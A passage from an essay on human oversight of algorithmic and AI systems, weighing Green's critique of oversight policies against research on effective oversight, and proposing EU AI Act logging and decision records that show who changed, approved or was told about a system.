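Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make this problem worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions without human involvement, while others protected officials' discretion or required their input to be meaningful. He argues that the policies depend on people spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors, which research suggests they do badly.

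Green's larger objection is that the rules make flawed systems look safe. An agency can buy a poor risk score, tell the public that an official always makes the final decision, and blame that official when the score does harm. The vendor and the managers who chose the tool then escape scrutiny. He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

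Green's doubts about people's abilities are too sweeping for some of the cases. Allegheny County's screeners compensated for many scores that were too low, and the Colorado teams did at least as well as a rule that followed their tool. Both groups had information that the software lacked and time to use it. By contrast, Vasquez had to wait for a rare failure, and Citigroup's trader had 711 warnings to read. The evidence suggests that oversight can work under good conditions, so Green's demand for proof in advance is more convincing than a general rejection of oversight would be.

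Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) try to specify those conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Vasquez had the power to brake. She could have seen the road, though she had no warning that the software was making errors. Her self-control failed, and the job did little to support it. Training her in how the software worked would not have improved her self-control.

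The conditions are harder to use as a legal test. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to reduce the risks substantially, and they admit that nobody has a settled measure of "safe enough". Their definition still excludes some common arrangements, such as having an employee click "approve" on every decision without really judging any of them. Baum and Laux therefore think Article 14, which requires effective oversight, can protect people better than the EU's data-protection rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, if that rule requires only that a person take part.

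In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2024) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows his remedy from democratic government, which assumes that officials will sometimes fail and places checks on them. For example, he argues that overseers should have to justify their decisions and that others should be able to review those decisions. He also finds that the AI Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective.

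Green and his critics are closer than they seem, since all of them want evidence and institutions to support the frontline operator. The AI Act provides some of this support. It requires a stop button and trained overseers with authority, and it requires the provider to correct faults, which is more than Vasquez had. But it doesn't require a deployer to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors. A hospital could run that test itself by including a few outputs known to be wrong, and others known to be right, in a training session.

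### Records that show who decided

After an incident, someone has to find out whether the frontline operator, her managers or the provider could have prevented it. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for long-lasting faults. The wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline lasted two and a half years, and the amiodarone fault at Brigham and Women's lasted more than three. If a vendor holds the logs on its own servers, the contract should give the hospital access to them.

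A log of outputs doesn't show why someone changed a threshold or who agreed to it. Trading firms in the EU already have to record who made and who approved each material change. Hospitals and employers could keep a similar record for AI systems, covering the questions below.

| Question | What to record | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The name, time and exact change, override or stop | Someone at Brigham and Women's broke the lead-test rule, and nobody recorded the edit |
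| On what information? | What the person saw, the software version and any known faults | Allegheny's screeners saw scores based on missing records |
| With whose approval? | Who agreed, who could have refused, and the tests they relied on | An xAI employee changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone to confirm it |
| Who heard about it? | When the deployer reported the problem and when the provider replied | A vendor that stays silent for 24 hours can shift its reporting duty to the deployer |

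In the threshold example, the entry would name the informatics specialist who made the change and the clinical lead who approved it. It would also record the 285 false flags that prompted the change, the test that showed five more missed haemorrhages a month, and the vendor's answer about whether the instructions allowed the change. If a patient later came to harm, an investigator could see whether the specialist and the lead had ignored a warning or had never received one.

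The record has to cover managers and engineers as closely as it covers frontline operators. Uber's cameras and software let investigators follow Vasquez's eyes and hands to a fraction of a second, but they couldn't record why the company removed the second operator, what risk assessment the managers had read, or who objected. Unless an organisation writes those things down when it makes the decision, its most detailed evidence will nearly always be about the person closest to the accident.
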